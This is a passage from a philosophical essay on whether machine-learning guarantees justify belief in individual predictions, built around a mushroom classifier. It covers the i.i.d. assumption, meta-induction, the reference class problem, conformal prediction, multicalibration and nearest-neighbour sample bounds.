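2. The mushrooms don't reveal which weeks those are. An edible mushroom could easily turn up whether the chance of poison is 2% or 30%, and so could a poisonous one.
3. To count its errors, the program would have to sort the weeks by their true chances.
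4. The i.i.d. assumption makes this unnecessary, because it implies that the chance is the same every week.
5. But those chances are what the program was supposed to learn. The guarantee therefore depends on a premise about its own target.

Kim and Kang call a derivation "proper" only if its premises are axioms, definitions, recorded observations or consequences of these. No finite record implies that all cases, including future ones, are i.i.d., so a derivation that assumes they are isn't proper. They conclude that a machine that relies on the i.i.d. assumption computes an answer but doesn't learn, and is right only by luck.

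### Whether the argument succeeds

Someone who assumes that the chance of poison never changes still needs data to estimate that chance. If 200 of 10,000 mushrooms are poisonous, she will estimate about 2%, and if 3,000 are, about 30%. Kim and Kang count a derivation as circular if it needs any global claim about its target, and the i.i.d. derivation is circular by that definition. But an argument normally begs the question only if its conclusion is already among its premises, and "the chance is always the same" doesn't contain "the chance is 2%". The problem with the premise is that the data don't establish it, and Hume already made that objection.

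Kim and Kang's proof also assumes that if a machine can learn something in the PAC sense, it can compute its own error. The PAC definition requires only that the error is probably small, even if its value remains unknown.

We also don't have to sort the weeks to find out which of two forecasts is better. We can count a poisonous mushroom as 1 and an edible one as 0, and penalize each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 2% has an average penalty of about 0.29. We can't tell from one mushroom which forecast is better, but we usually can from a hundred. This works even if the chance varies from week to week. Over a long run, the difference between two forecasters' average penalties is almost certainly close to the difference between their average squared distances from the true chances.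 We can therefore learn which forecaster has been closer to the true chances, though not how close either one was.

#### Labels that an expert can check

An expert can tell whether a label predicted by the mushroom classifier is wrong, so counting the 200 errors doesn't depend on the i.i.d. assumption. Kim and Kang themselves distinguish their case from ones in which the correct answer becomes known. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024), they made a broader charge against Valiant's theory. They argued that to satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, a machine would already have to learn that the distribution is identical. But the PAC guarantee requires only that the examples are i.i.d., not that anyone knows it. On the simplest version of Goldman's view, that would be enough for justification.

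Their argument does apply to the forager in another way. She wants to conclude that her label is probably right, but the chance that the classifier will mislabel the next photograph is itself a true probability. An expert can identify each mistake but can't observe this chance, which could be 1% in dry weeks and 10% in wet ones. So she can count the errors without assuming anything about the distribution, but she has to assume that her photograph is like the others if she wants to use the count to give her own label a 98% chance of being right.

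#### Proof from the record alone

Kim and Kang say that to have learned a true probability, a machine must also prove, using only logic, mathematics and its recorded observations, that its estimates will converge on that probability. Their one example that meets this requirement is the probability of a given sentence in the finite collection of everything people have said or written so far. If the collection held a billion sentences and one of them occurred 500 times, counting would show that its probability was 500 in a billion.

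That is a fact about the record, not a prediction. The forager's equivalent would be the error rate among the 10,000 test photographs, which is exactly 2% regardless of what the forager finds in the woods. Kim and Kang offer their result as a clue to why language models succeed, but they leave open the probability of a sentence that nobody has used yet, and language models deal with new sentences all the time.

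So demanding a proof of convergence from the record alone seems too strict. Hume said we can't have that kind of proof for anything unobserved. Neither a tested classifier nor a horoscope can provide it, and we need a standard that can tell them apart.

#### Whether the evidence does any work

Kim and Kang also object that a guarantee derived from the i.i.d. assumption holds whatever the data are, so the data do nothing to justify the result. The theorem does hold whatever the data are, but what we infer with it depends on them. Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 percentage points is the same whatever the test error is, but with 3,000 errors instead of 200, we would infer an expected error between 28.6% and 31.4% and reject the classifier.

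We can't tell from the number of errors whether the i.i.d. assumption is true, but other features of the data can count against it. If all 200 errors were among the last 300 photographs, the developers would have good reason to doubt the assumption, and they could use statistical tests designed to check it. The assumption is an axiom in Kim and Kang's formal system and can't be revised within it, but developers can give it up in practice.

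### Justifying a strategy as the best available

It may be possible to answer Hume without assuming anything about the data. Hans Reichenbach tried to do this in the 1930s by arguing only that induction works if any method does, not that it is reliable. To estimate how often mushrooms are poisonous in the long run, we can project the frequency we have seen so far. This method will find the long-run frequency if the observed frequency settles down, and otherwise there is no long-run frequency to find. As Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, the argument fails because a sequence may be predictable even if its frequencies never settle down, since a clairvoyant could still get every mushroom right.

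Schurz's solution is to apply induction to prediction methods instead of events, which he calls meta-induction. If a clairvoyant really did predict better than scientists, a meta-inductivist would notice and start to follow her. Schurz uses results from a branch of machine learning that studies how to combine the advice of experts. In each round, *m* methods make predictions, the meta-inductivist combines them, and then the outcome comes to light. Each method gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the distance between its prediction and the outcome. If *S*ₙ(*i*) is method *i*'s total score after *n* rounds, its weight is

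*w*ₙ(*i*) = e^(η*S*ₙ(*i*)), where η = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)).

The meta-inductivist's next prediction is the average of the methods' predictions, weighted by these numbers. Suppose two classifiers have total scores of 8 and 6 after nine mushrooms. Then η is about 0.74, and the better classifier gets 82% of the weight. If the better classifier gives the next mushroom a 90% chance of being edible and the other gives it 40%, the combined forecast is 81%.

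The meta-inductivist's regret is the amount by which the best method's average score exceeds her own. After *n* rounds, it is at most

1.78·√(ln *m* / *n*).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.085. So if the best of ten classifiers has an average score of 0.98, the combined forecasts score at least 0.89. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 73,000 rounds. (Schurz gives the constant as 1.77, which makes no practical difference.) The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary, so it doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption or any other assumption about the data.

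It matters that the meta-inductivist can give probabilities. Suppose one classifier always answers "edible", another always answers "poisonous", and she has to choose one answer each time. An adversary who knew her strategy could make every mushroom the opposite of what she says. She would never be right, although one of the two classifiers would be right at least half the time. If she could forecast 50% each time, she would score 0.5 in every round, whatever the adversary did. Sterkenburg notes that no strategy is optimal for plain yes-or-no predictions unless it may use probabilities or make random choices.

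Spelda and Stritecky propose meta-induction as a basis for relying on machine learning. They suggest keeping public records of how well different training methods do in actual use, and weighting them accordingly. We could then justify our choice as the best one available, without having to show that it is reliable.

This requires someone to find out the correct answers. If the answers come late, regret may be higher in the meantime. And nobody can check a reconstructed image of a distant object in space, or an estimate of the climate millions of years ago, against the thing itself. Spelda and Stritecky accept that in such cases people have to rely on simulated or local data, and can't establish without circularity that these data resemble the real target.

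### What meta-induction justifies

The best available strategy can still be bad. If the best of ten classifiers had an average score of only 0.6, the bound would guarantee about 0.51. The bound also compares only scores up to the present, which is why Hume's argument doesn't refute it. It would hold throughout even if all ten classifiers did well on 1,000 mushrooms and then failed on the next 1,000.

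The no-free-lunch theorems don't refute Schurz's approach either. Wolpert claims that it favours a weighting like the one that gave red caps a 75% chance of being edible. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that meta-induction isn't tied to any particular weighting. In a world where learning is impossible, no method can be expected to score better than guessing, and the meta-inductivist still does almost as well as the best of them.

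Schurz justifies ordinary induction in two steps. He first gives a mathematical argument that meta-induction is optimal. He then observes that methods which project past patterns have done better than their rivals, so meta-induction now favours them. He argues that this isn't circular, because the mathematical step doesn't assume that induction works. Sterkenburg points out that the empirical step needs something like a single scientific method with a clearly better record. This is less of a problem for classifiers, because each is a definite program whose successes we can count.

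Two candidates with equally good records can make opposite predictions. Suppose one candidate copies the best classifier for 1,000 mushrooms and then gives the opposite answer. After 1,000 rounds, it has the same record as the best classifier and therefore the same weight. If these two have nearly all the weight and the best classifier is certain that the next mushroom is edible, the combined forecast is about 50%. The bound doesn't exclude the copycat, and meta-induction would begin to favour the best classifier only after the copycat had made some mistakes. Schurz says that including similar artificial candidates would be unreasonable because they are complicated and arbitrary. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about which methods deserve to be considered, much like the choice of a model in Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account. *Identification and indetermination in the meta inductive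 approach to induction* likewise grants Schurz the mathematical step but argues that the empirical one still faces significant obstacles.

New classifiers also appear all the time. In a second paper, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a form of optimality that allows for a growing pool of methods. A reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools that grow less than exponentially. The formula for the bound suggests why this limit exists. If the number of methods doubled every round, ln *m* / *n* would stay at about 0.69 and the bound would stay near 1.5, which would rule nothing out because no score can exceed 1.

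Sterkenburg's other objection is that meta-induction can justify following inductive methods only for now, not in general. Schurz distinguishes two readings of "for now." If it means that future evidence could overturn the justification, he agrees, but says that this is true of every scientific theory. He takes more seriously the reading that meta-induction justifies predictions only about the next event, not about the more distant future.

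His answer is to have the methods compete on many different tasks. They might predict events further ahead, work from reordered evidence, or "predict" past events that nobody used in designing them. He then argues that we are justified in believing that events of a given kind are exchangeable if three conditions hold:

- the combined forecasts stay about the same when we reorder the evidence;
- the methods have competed on enough different sequences that nobody could practically have contrived this result;
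- the candidates include a simple inductive rule, as well as methods that always give a high probability to one particular outcome.

If this works, exchangeability, which learning theory assumes, becomes a conclusion drawn from evidence. Schurz admits that the method can't support laws meant to hold forever. The method also has to exclude the copycat again, because a candidate that will only start to differ in the future does equally well on every task we can set today.

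The restriction to the next event hardly matters to the forager, who is asking about only one mushroom. A bigger problem for her, which Schurz acknowledges, is that justifying a method doesn't automatically justify believing its individual predictions. If the best method is only slightly better than guessing, it is rational to use it but suspend judgement about whether its answer is true. For probabilities, he proposes that if we must act as though we accept one of the available forecasts, it is rational for our degree of belief to match the one that meta-induction recommends.

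But the forager may not need an exact forecast. If she would throw the mushroom away whenever the chance of poison exceeded one in a thousand, she would do the same at 2% as at 30%. And even when someone does need an exact figure, the fact that a forecast is the best available is a reason to act on it, but not to think it is close to the true chance.

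## Does a guarantee about the average case cover a single case?

Set aside Hume's problem and assume the forager's photograph is i.i.d. with the 10,000 test photographs. Before she sets out, the chance that the classifier will mislabel the next photograph she takes is about 2%. This already describes one case, so the reliability view needs no extra step to get from many mushrooms to one. But once she has taken the photograph, she knows what it looks like, and the 2% is an average over photographs that look very different.

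### How an average can hide certain failure

Suppose 2% of photographs show mushrooms whose caps haven't opened yet, and the classifier mislabels all of these and no others. Its expected error is 2%, and Hoeffding's inequality applies just as it would if the errors were scattered at random. Yet anyone who photographs an unopened mushroom will always get a wrong label. Users could have known this if the developers had sorted their 200 test errors by the age of the mushroom.

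The i.i.d. assumption implies that unopened mushrooms are as common in the woods as in the test set, but it doesn't limit how unevenly the errors are distributed.

Even the classifier's label affects how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose 9,000 of the test photographs show edible mushrooms and 1,000 show poisonous ones, and the classifier mislabels 50 of the edible ones and 150 of the poisonous ones. Its overall error rate is 2%, but it is wrong in 1.6% of the 9,100 cases it labels "edible" and 5.6% of the 900 it labels "poisonous". Someone who has read the label should therefore use the error rate for that label instead of the 2%.

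If we continue in this way, we end up with no probability. The classifier always gives the same label to the same photograph, and the mushroom in the forager's hand is either edible or not, so her label is either right or wrong. We can get a probability between 0 and 1 only by treating her mushroom as one of a group.

### The reference class problem

Suppose her photograph shows a white-capped mushroom growing on a stump, and the developers can sort the test photographs by both features.

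| Test photographs | Number | Mislabelled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| White caps | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| On stumps | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| White caps on stumps | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Her photograph belongs to all four groups, and all four counts are correct. A reference class is the group whose frequency we use as the probability for one member. The reference class problem is that the counts don't determine which group to use.

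Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, reviews Reichenbach's standard advice to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This doesn't help the forager much. White-capped mushrooms and mushrooms on stumps are both narrower classes than all mushrooms, but neither contains the other. The class of white-capped mushrooms on stumps is narrower still, but its three correct labels are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 63%.

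The philosopher Wesley Salmon added that the class should be homogeneous, meaning that we should divide it by every feature known to change the probability and by no others. This rules out dividing by the day of the week, but if both cap colour and stumps matter, we are left with the three photographs again.

Courts have faced the same problem. In 1991, officers at Kennedy Airport in New York caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and evidence showed he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which treats Shonubi as a class of one, but the judgment based on it did not stand because it lacked "specific evidence". A second estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Buchholz notes that it was unclear why the class should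 be Nigerian smugglers at that airport rather than all smugglers there, or smugglers in general. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, so he belonged to that class too.

More data would help with the mushrooms, since 3,000 white caps on stumps would give a reliable rate. But the forager could then mention the moss on the stump, and a detailed enough description will fit only her photograph.

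### Whether deep networks escape the problem

Buchholz argues that deep networks can sometimes satisfy all these demands. An image network uses every pixel, so it starts from a very narrow class, and a large data set makes its statistics reliable. Using so many features normally leads to overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its training examples and does badly on new ones, but large networks often avoid this. As researchers enlarge a network, its error on new data typically falls, rises until the network is just big enough to fit every training example, then falls again, often to a new low.

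Buchholz argues that the class is also homogeneous because the network uses all the relevant features and only those. Training lowers the error on the examples as far as possible, which requires using every relevant feature. The usual training algorithm also tends to end with small weights, which removes features that contribute nothing. Buchholz limits the claim to predictions from data with very many features, and he concedes that training may stop short of the lowest error and that tiny changes to an input cause some networks to make wrong predictions.

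The first part of the argument seems wrong. If every edible mushroom in the training photographs were in a wicker basket and every poisonous one were not, a network could reach zero training error by detecting baskets. Cap shape would still be relevant, but using it couldn't lower the training error further.

Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular inputs. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) review many such findings in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, or model multiplicity. The two mushroom networks that gave the forager opposite labels, despite identical track records, were an example. Such disagreement is also direct evidence against the conclusion that training finds the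 one suitable class for each input, because if it did, the networks should agree.

One remedy is to average the outputs of many networks. The average varies less as the number of networks grows, but two small ensembles can still disagree. Banerjee and colleagues therefore score each prediction by how clearly the ensemble favours one label and by how much each network's output varies under small changes to its internal representation of the input. Predictions with low scores go to a human expert. In tests on language and tabular data, far fewer wrong predictions went unchecked with ensembles than with a single model, though moderately more cases went to the expert. Banerjee and colleagues stress that models can agree and all be wrong, as would happen if ten networks had all learned to detect baskets.

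Even if Buchholz were right, he would have explained only how a network produces a label. The forager also wants to know how far to trust that label. For this she needs the network's error rate on some group of photographs, and the network doesn't determine which group to use.

### Split conformal prediction

Another approach is to report the uncertainty of each prediction by returning a set of labels. Split conformal prediction does this for any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general procedure. The following example applies it to a small mushroom network, with nine held-out calibration photographs and a target coverage of 80%.

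1. For each calibration photograph, subtract from 1 the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80.
2. Multiply the target by the number of calibration photographs plus one, and round up if necessary. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the eighth smallest score, 0.60, becomes the threshold.
3. For a new photograph, work out the score that each label would have if it were correct, and keep the labels whose scores don't exceed the threshold. Here this means keeping any label to which the network gives a probability of at least 40%.

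If the network gives "edible" 90%, the set contains only "edible". If it gives "edible" 55% and "poisonous" 45%, the set contains both.

The set has at least an 80% probability of containing the correct label. If the new photograph is exchangeable with the nine others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, leaving ties aside. The set contains the correct label exactly when that rank is between 1 and 8, which happens 8 times in 10. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the network, although a bad network will produce larger sets.

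This argument uses the calibration photographs to draw a conclusion about the next photograph directly, without first estimating the expected error. But the 80% is an average over possible calibration photographs as well as possible new ones. If the data are i.i.d., there is about a 7% chance that nine calibration photographs will give a threshold that covers fewer than 60% of new photographs. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation, and with 10,000 photographs the coverage would almost always be within about a percentage point of 80%.

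More data doesn't remove the average over new photographs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, using ranges with 95% coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients. If *C*(*X*) is the prediction set for input *X*, and α is the share of misses we tolerate, the doctor has the marginal guarantee

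P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α,

while each patient would want the conditional guarantee

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every input *x*.

### Why no method can guarantee every input

Earlier work by Vovk, and by Lei and Wasserman, showed that no useful method can give the conditional guarantee for every possible distribution. The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook adds an exception too rare to notice. Suppose a method gave the guarantee at 95%, using 10,000 examples.

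1. Choose any photograph, say a perfect picture of a chanterelle, and any label, say "poisonous".
2. Imagine a second distribution that is the same as the real one except that, once in a billion draws on average, it yields exactly this photograph with the label "poisonous".
3. Under the real distribution, this exact photograph has zero probability. Under the second distribution, it therefore always comes with the label "poisonous", so the method must include "poisonous" in its set for this photograph at least 95% of the time.
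4. The chance that 10,000 draws from the second distribution include the planted photograph is at most 1 in 100,000. Without it, they are just like draws from the real distribution. The method must therefore include "poisonous" almost as often under the real distribution, and making the exception still rarer closes the gap.
5. The same argument applies to "edible". Each label is in the set at least 95% of the time, so both are in it at least 90% of the time.

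The method would do no better than ignoring the photograph and returning both labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. This holds for every photograph, even when the real distribution is very simple, because the method must also allow for complicated ones. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar limit by rewriting conditional coverage as marginal coverage over another class of distributions.

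The number of possible digital photographs is finite, so some exact photographs may have a positive probability, but this makes little practical difference. When inputs have only a few possible values, developers can calibrate separately for each value and get the conditional guarantee. If they did this for whole photographs, nearly every new photograph would be missing from the calibration set and would therefore get both labels.

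Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell within one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. But the resulting prediction sets are usually very large, and they proved that no method can do much better if it has to work for every distribution and every group of that size. Those groups include artificial ones, such as a tenth of the population chosen to contain as many misses as possible.

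### What group-wise and local methods recover

If developers name the groups in advance, they can calibrate within each one. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength: Marginal Validity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that each group then has fewer calibration examples. For a 95% target, a group needs at least 19, so the three white-capped mushrooms on stumps wouldn't be enough. With fewer than 19, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains both labels.

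When groups overlap, the reference class problem returns. Barber and colleagues' method for this case computes a threshold for each listed group that contains the input, leaving out groups that are too small, and uses the most cautious one. The forager would probably get the threshold for stumps. The method uses that threshold because a less cautious one could break the guarantee for mushrooms on stumps as a group, which doesn't imply that stumps are the right class for her. The method becomes useless if the list of groups is too rich for the amount of data.

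Local methods give more weight to calibration examples near the new input. In Hore and Barber's version, the program picks a random point near the input and weights the examples by closeness to that point. According to *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026), this gives exact coverage conditional on the random point. The guarantee is still an average, taken over the inputs that might have led to the same point rather than the whole population.

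Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, prove a stronger result for this method by assuming more. The main assumptions are that the distribution of scores changes smoothly from one input to the next and that no part of the input space is too sparse. Then, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, the coverage error at every input near the random point is at most a constant times

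*h*^β + √(log(4/δ) / (*nph*^*d*)) + log(4/δ) / (*nph*^*d*).

Here *h* is the width of the neighbourhood, β measures smoothness, *n* is the number of calibration examples, *p* is the lowest density of inputs, and *d* is the number of dimensions. Widening the neighbourhood increases the first term because it includes examples less like the input, while narrowing it increases the other terms because it contains fewer examples. With the best width, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−β/(2β + *d*)). If β is 1, halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples in two dimensions and about 262,000 times as many in sixteen.

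Other recent results have similar limits. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) proves a coverage bound for a single input based on its nearest neighbours, again under local regularity conditions. A bound in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) applies to any group, but it is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so it is uninformative when the group is a single input.

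In *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026) sort inputs into clusters by the network's internal representation of them and estimate how common each label is in each cluster. The conformal procedure uses these local frequencies, mixed with the network's probabilities. In 15 of 16 comparisons with other methods, on image and text data with 100 or more classes, their method brought the largest share of classes up to the target coverage.

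This is a practical improvement, but its guarantee is still marginal. Lavi and colleagues prove local coverage only for the case where the method has recovered the true probability of every label for every input. A forager who had those probabilities would hardly need a prediction set. I.i.d. sampling ensures neither this condition nor the smoothness that Conrad and colleagues assume.

### Multicalibration

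A model can also give a probability for each case, and we can check these probabilities against many groups at once. Suppose a second model forecasts the chance that the classifier has mislabelled a given photograph. The second model is consistent with a group if its average forecast for that group is close to the classifier's actual error rate there. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the term "multicalibrated" for a model that is consistent with every group on a chosen list.

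They also showed how to make a model multicalibrated. If the model forecasts an average error rate of 2% for mushrooms on stumps, and the classifier mislabels 12% of them, we raise each of those forecasts by 10 percentage points. This lowers the average squared error of the forecasts in that group by 0.1², or 0.01. The correction may make the forecasts for another group less accurate, so we then correct those. Every correction lowers the overall squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

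The forager's forecast can therefore be consistent with the figures for both white caps and stumps, but those figures hardly constrain the forecast for her own mushroom. Raising the forecast for the three white-capped mushrooms on stumps from 1% to 60% would increase the average forecast for stumps by about 0.35 percentage points and the average for white caps by about 0.22. Two models could differ this much about her mushroom and both count as multicalibrated.

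Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein published a theorem in 2023 that limits how often this can happen. Suppose two models fit every group on the list, but their forecasts differ by more than 5 percentage points for more than 5% of photographs.

1. Divide the photographs on which they differ this much into those where the first model's forecast is higher and those where the second's is. At least one of these groups contains more than 2.5% of all photographs.
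2. In that group, the two average forecasts differ by more than 5 points. Whatever the actual error rate is, at least one model must be off by more than 2.5 points.
3. Collect enough labelled photographs from the group to find out which model is wrong, and correct its forecasts. This lowers its squared error.
4. Repeat until the models no longer differ by more than 5 points on more than 5% of photographs.

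So the cases where the two models disagree form a reference class that can prove one of them wrong. The procedure needs i.i.d. data but assumes nothing else about the distribution, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of features. If both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, it takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

This largely solves the problem for a hospital that has two models for predicting which patients will be readmitted and wants to know where to send its nurses. The models can't fit the evidence equally well and still disagree about a large share of its patients. But they may still disagree about a single patient. With a tolerance of 5%, the theorem wouldn't apply to two mushroom classifiers that disagree on 4% of photographs. By the same formula, reducing the tolerance to 1% would take about 9.5 million labelled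 photographs, and the forager's photograph could still be among the 1% or fewer on which the classifiers disagree. Even if they agreed about her photograph, both could be wrong.

### Whether one grave error can undermine a good record

An error rate also doesn't measure how bad each error is. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that a single egregious error can oblige us to stop considering an algorithm reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, considers this a serious challenge to his own view and illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket. Part of its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because the software failed when storing a 64-bit number in 16 bits.

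Durán's reply first separates random errors from systematic ones. If an error doesn't recur when we run the algorithm again under similar conditions, he considers it bad luck, and we can keep trusting the algorithm. If it does recur, the response depends on what went wrong. When circumstances have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, we should suspend our trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm. When our reason for trusting the algorithm was bad, we should find a better reason if we can. When nobody thought to make the relevant check, experts' scrutiny should take precedence over the algorithm's record. Durán's example is NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

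Running the algorithm again doesn't help with a network whose weights are fixed, because every error will look systematic. Trying other photographs of the same kind would be more useful, but we need to decide what kind that is, which is the reference class problem again.

Humphreys is right that one error can remove someone's justification, but the seriousness of the error doesn't seem to be the reason. The pet owner's case gives other pet owners much more reason to distrust their scores than it gives people without pets. A harmless mistake with the same cause would have been equally good evidence. Serious errors matter more in practice because people investigate them and because they affect how much risk is worth taking. If the forager hears that the classifier once labelled a death cap "edible", its error rate is still about 2%, and she should ask whether that photograph resembled hers.

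### What would settle the question

Developers could settle part of this by collecting more data and measuring the error rate separately for groups of photographs. The groups would be based on features a forager can easily report, such as the age of the mushroom, what it grows on and the light. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the rates for 1,000 groups to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all of them at once, takes about 13,000 test photographs per group. If the smallest group makes up 1% of photographs, that is about 1.3 million in total. If every rate were close to 2%, a forager who knew only which of these groups her photograph belonged to would have no reason to prefer another figure. But if the rate for mushrooms on stumps were 12%, a forager who found hers on a stump would have a reason to stop relying on the 2% figure.

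No test of this kind can show how likely the classifier is to be wrong about her photograph alone. To estimate that, she would need to assume that the classifier's error rate is similar for similar photographs, and the evidence for that assumption would have to come from what is known about mushrooms and the classifier.

Data can't settle what justification requires. If she were justified only when no further fact would change the probability, statistics could never justify a belief about a single case, because further facts would eventually show whether her mushroom is edible. Halley's figures, for example, wouldn't have justified any belief about a particular buyer of an annuity.

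It seems more reasonable to require only that she use the information she has. The average then covers her case until she notices something she has reason to think matters. This standard isn't quite enough either, since it would reward her for not looking at the stump. She should also have to look for information that is easy to get, and how hard she should look presumably depends on what she plans to do with the mushroom. Turning it over to look at the gills takes a few seconds, while sending it to a laboratory could take days.

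## When is closeness to a training example evidence?

To estimate the risk from her own mushroom, the forager has to assume that photographs close to hers mostly show mushrooms like hers. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace this idea to the *Book of Optics*, in which the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen explained how we recognize things by sight. He allowed that some objects are too unlike anything familiar for us to recognize. We have to state the forager's assumption exactly, as a premise that links distance to labels, before we can tell how strongly a close example supports a prediction.

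### The smoothness premise

Let η(*x*) be the probability that a mushroom is poisonous, given that its photograph is *x*. The usual premise is that this probability changes slowly from one photograph to the next:

|η(*x*) − η(*x*′)| ≤ *C* · ρ(*x*, *x*′)^α.

Here ρ is the distance between two photographs, and *C* and α are positive constants. If both constants are 1, the chance of poison can differ by at most 5 percentage points between photographs that are 0.05 apart. If α is ½ instead, it can differ by up to about 22 points.

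Species that look exactly alike don't violate the premise. If 30% of the mushrooms that look just like the forager's are poisonous, η is 30% there, and it may be close to 30% for similar photographs. Species that differ by a small visible sign, such as a faint ring on the stem, cause the trouble. If the ring moves a photograph by only 0.01 but raises the chance of poison from 0 to 1, then *C* has to be at least 100 when α is 1.

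### Noise and distance

The simplest estimate of η(*x*) is the share of poisonous mushrooms among the *k* nearest training photographs. Its error is the sum of two parts:

- the difference between the neighbours' actual labels and their average chance of being poisonous;
- the difference between that average chance and the chance for the new photograph.

The first part is noise. Even if all the neighbours looked exactly like the forager's mushroom, their labels would vary like coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that noise shifts the estimate by ε/2 or more is at most 2e^(−*k*ε²/2), so using more neighbours helps. Because of noise alone, her twelve edible neighbours are still consistent with a 22% chance of poison.

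The second part comes from distance and, under the smoothness premise, is at most *C* times *r*^α, where *r* is the distance to the farthest neighbour. Using more neighbours increases this part because the added ones are farther away. If the program used every training photograph, there would be very little noise, but the forager would get the same estimate whatever she photographed.

More training data eases this conflict by bringing the neighbours closer. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, in the limit of infinitely many examples, the nearest neighbour is so close that it has the same chance *p* of being poisonous as the new mushroom. If we copy its label, we are wrong whenever exactly one of the two is poisonous, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the likelier label, is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller.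 If *p* is 2%, for example, copying the neighbour fails 3.9% of the time and the Bayes-optimal classifier fails 2% of the time. Averaged over all inputs, copying fails at most twice as often as the Bayes-optimal classifier. But we can't tell from this result how many examples are enough.

### How many examples it takes

Chen and Shah give sufficient conditions for a single photograph. Let *P* be the probability that a random training photograph lies within distance (ε/2*C*)^(1/α) of it, which is close enough to keep the error from distance below ε/2. With *n* training examples, the estimate is within ε of the true chance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, if

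*n* ≥ (8/*P*) ln(2/δ) and (2/ε²) ln(4/δ) ≤ *k* ≤ *nP*/2.

The lower limit on *k* controls the noise, and the upper limit keeps the neighbours close. Together they require *n* to be at least 2*k*/*P*.

Suppose each photograph has *d* features, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the distance between two photographs is their largest difference in any feature. If *C* and α are 1, and ε and δ are 0.1, then *k* must be at least 738 and the neighbours must lie within 0.05. For a photograph in a corner of the range, *P* is 0.05^*d*.

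| | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a training photograph is close enough | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Examples needed by the first condition | 9,600 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Examples needed to fit in 738 neighbours | 590,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row shows that in ten dimensions the guarantee requires nearly two million photographs for every person on Earth. Chen and Shah's theorem about the average error over new photographs requires even more with the same settings, 1.2 million in two dimensions and 3 × 10¹⁶ in ten. The guarantee requires fewer for a photograph in the middle of the range, about 150,000 in two dimensions and 15 trillion in ten, because such a photograph can have neighbours on both sides.

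In high dimensions, a neighbourhood is either nearly empty or not local. A cube with 1% of the volume of a larger cube has sides 10% as long in two dimensions, 63% as long in ten and about 95% as long in a hundred. So in a hundred dimensions, the nearest 1% of the training photographs can differ from the forager's across almost the whole range of every feature.

Twelve neighbours may still be useful despite these figures, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Also, *d* measures how quickly a neighbourhood empties as it shrinks, and it need not equal the number of pixels. If photographs of mushrooms vary in only five ways, *d* is about five.

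Finding the more likely label is also much easier than estimating a probability. If the true chance of poison is 2%, an estimate that is off by 40 points is still below 50%. With ε set to 0.4, the requirement drops to about 2,400 photographs in two dimensions and 920 million in ten. But the forager can use this result only if she already knows that her photograph isn't a doubtful case, and she still won't know whether the risk is 2% or 9%.

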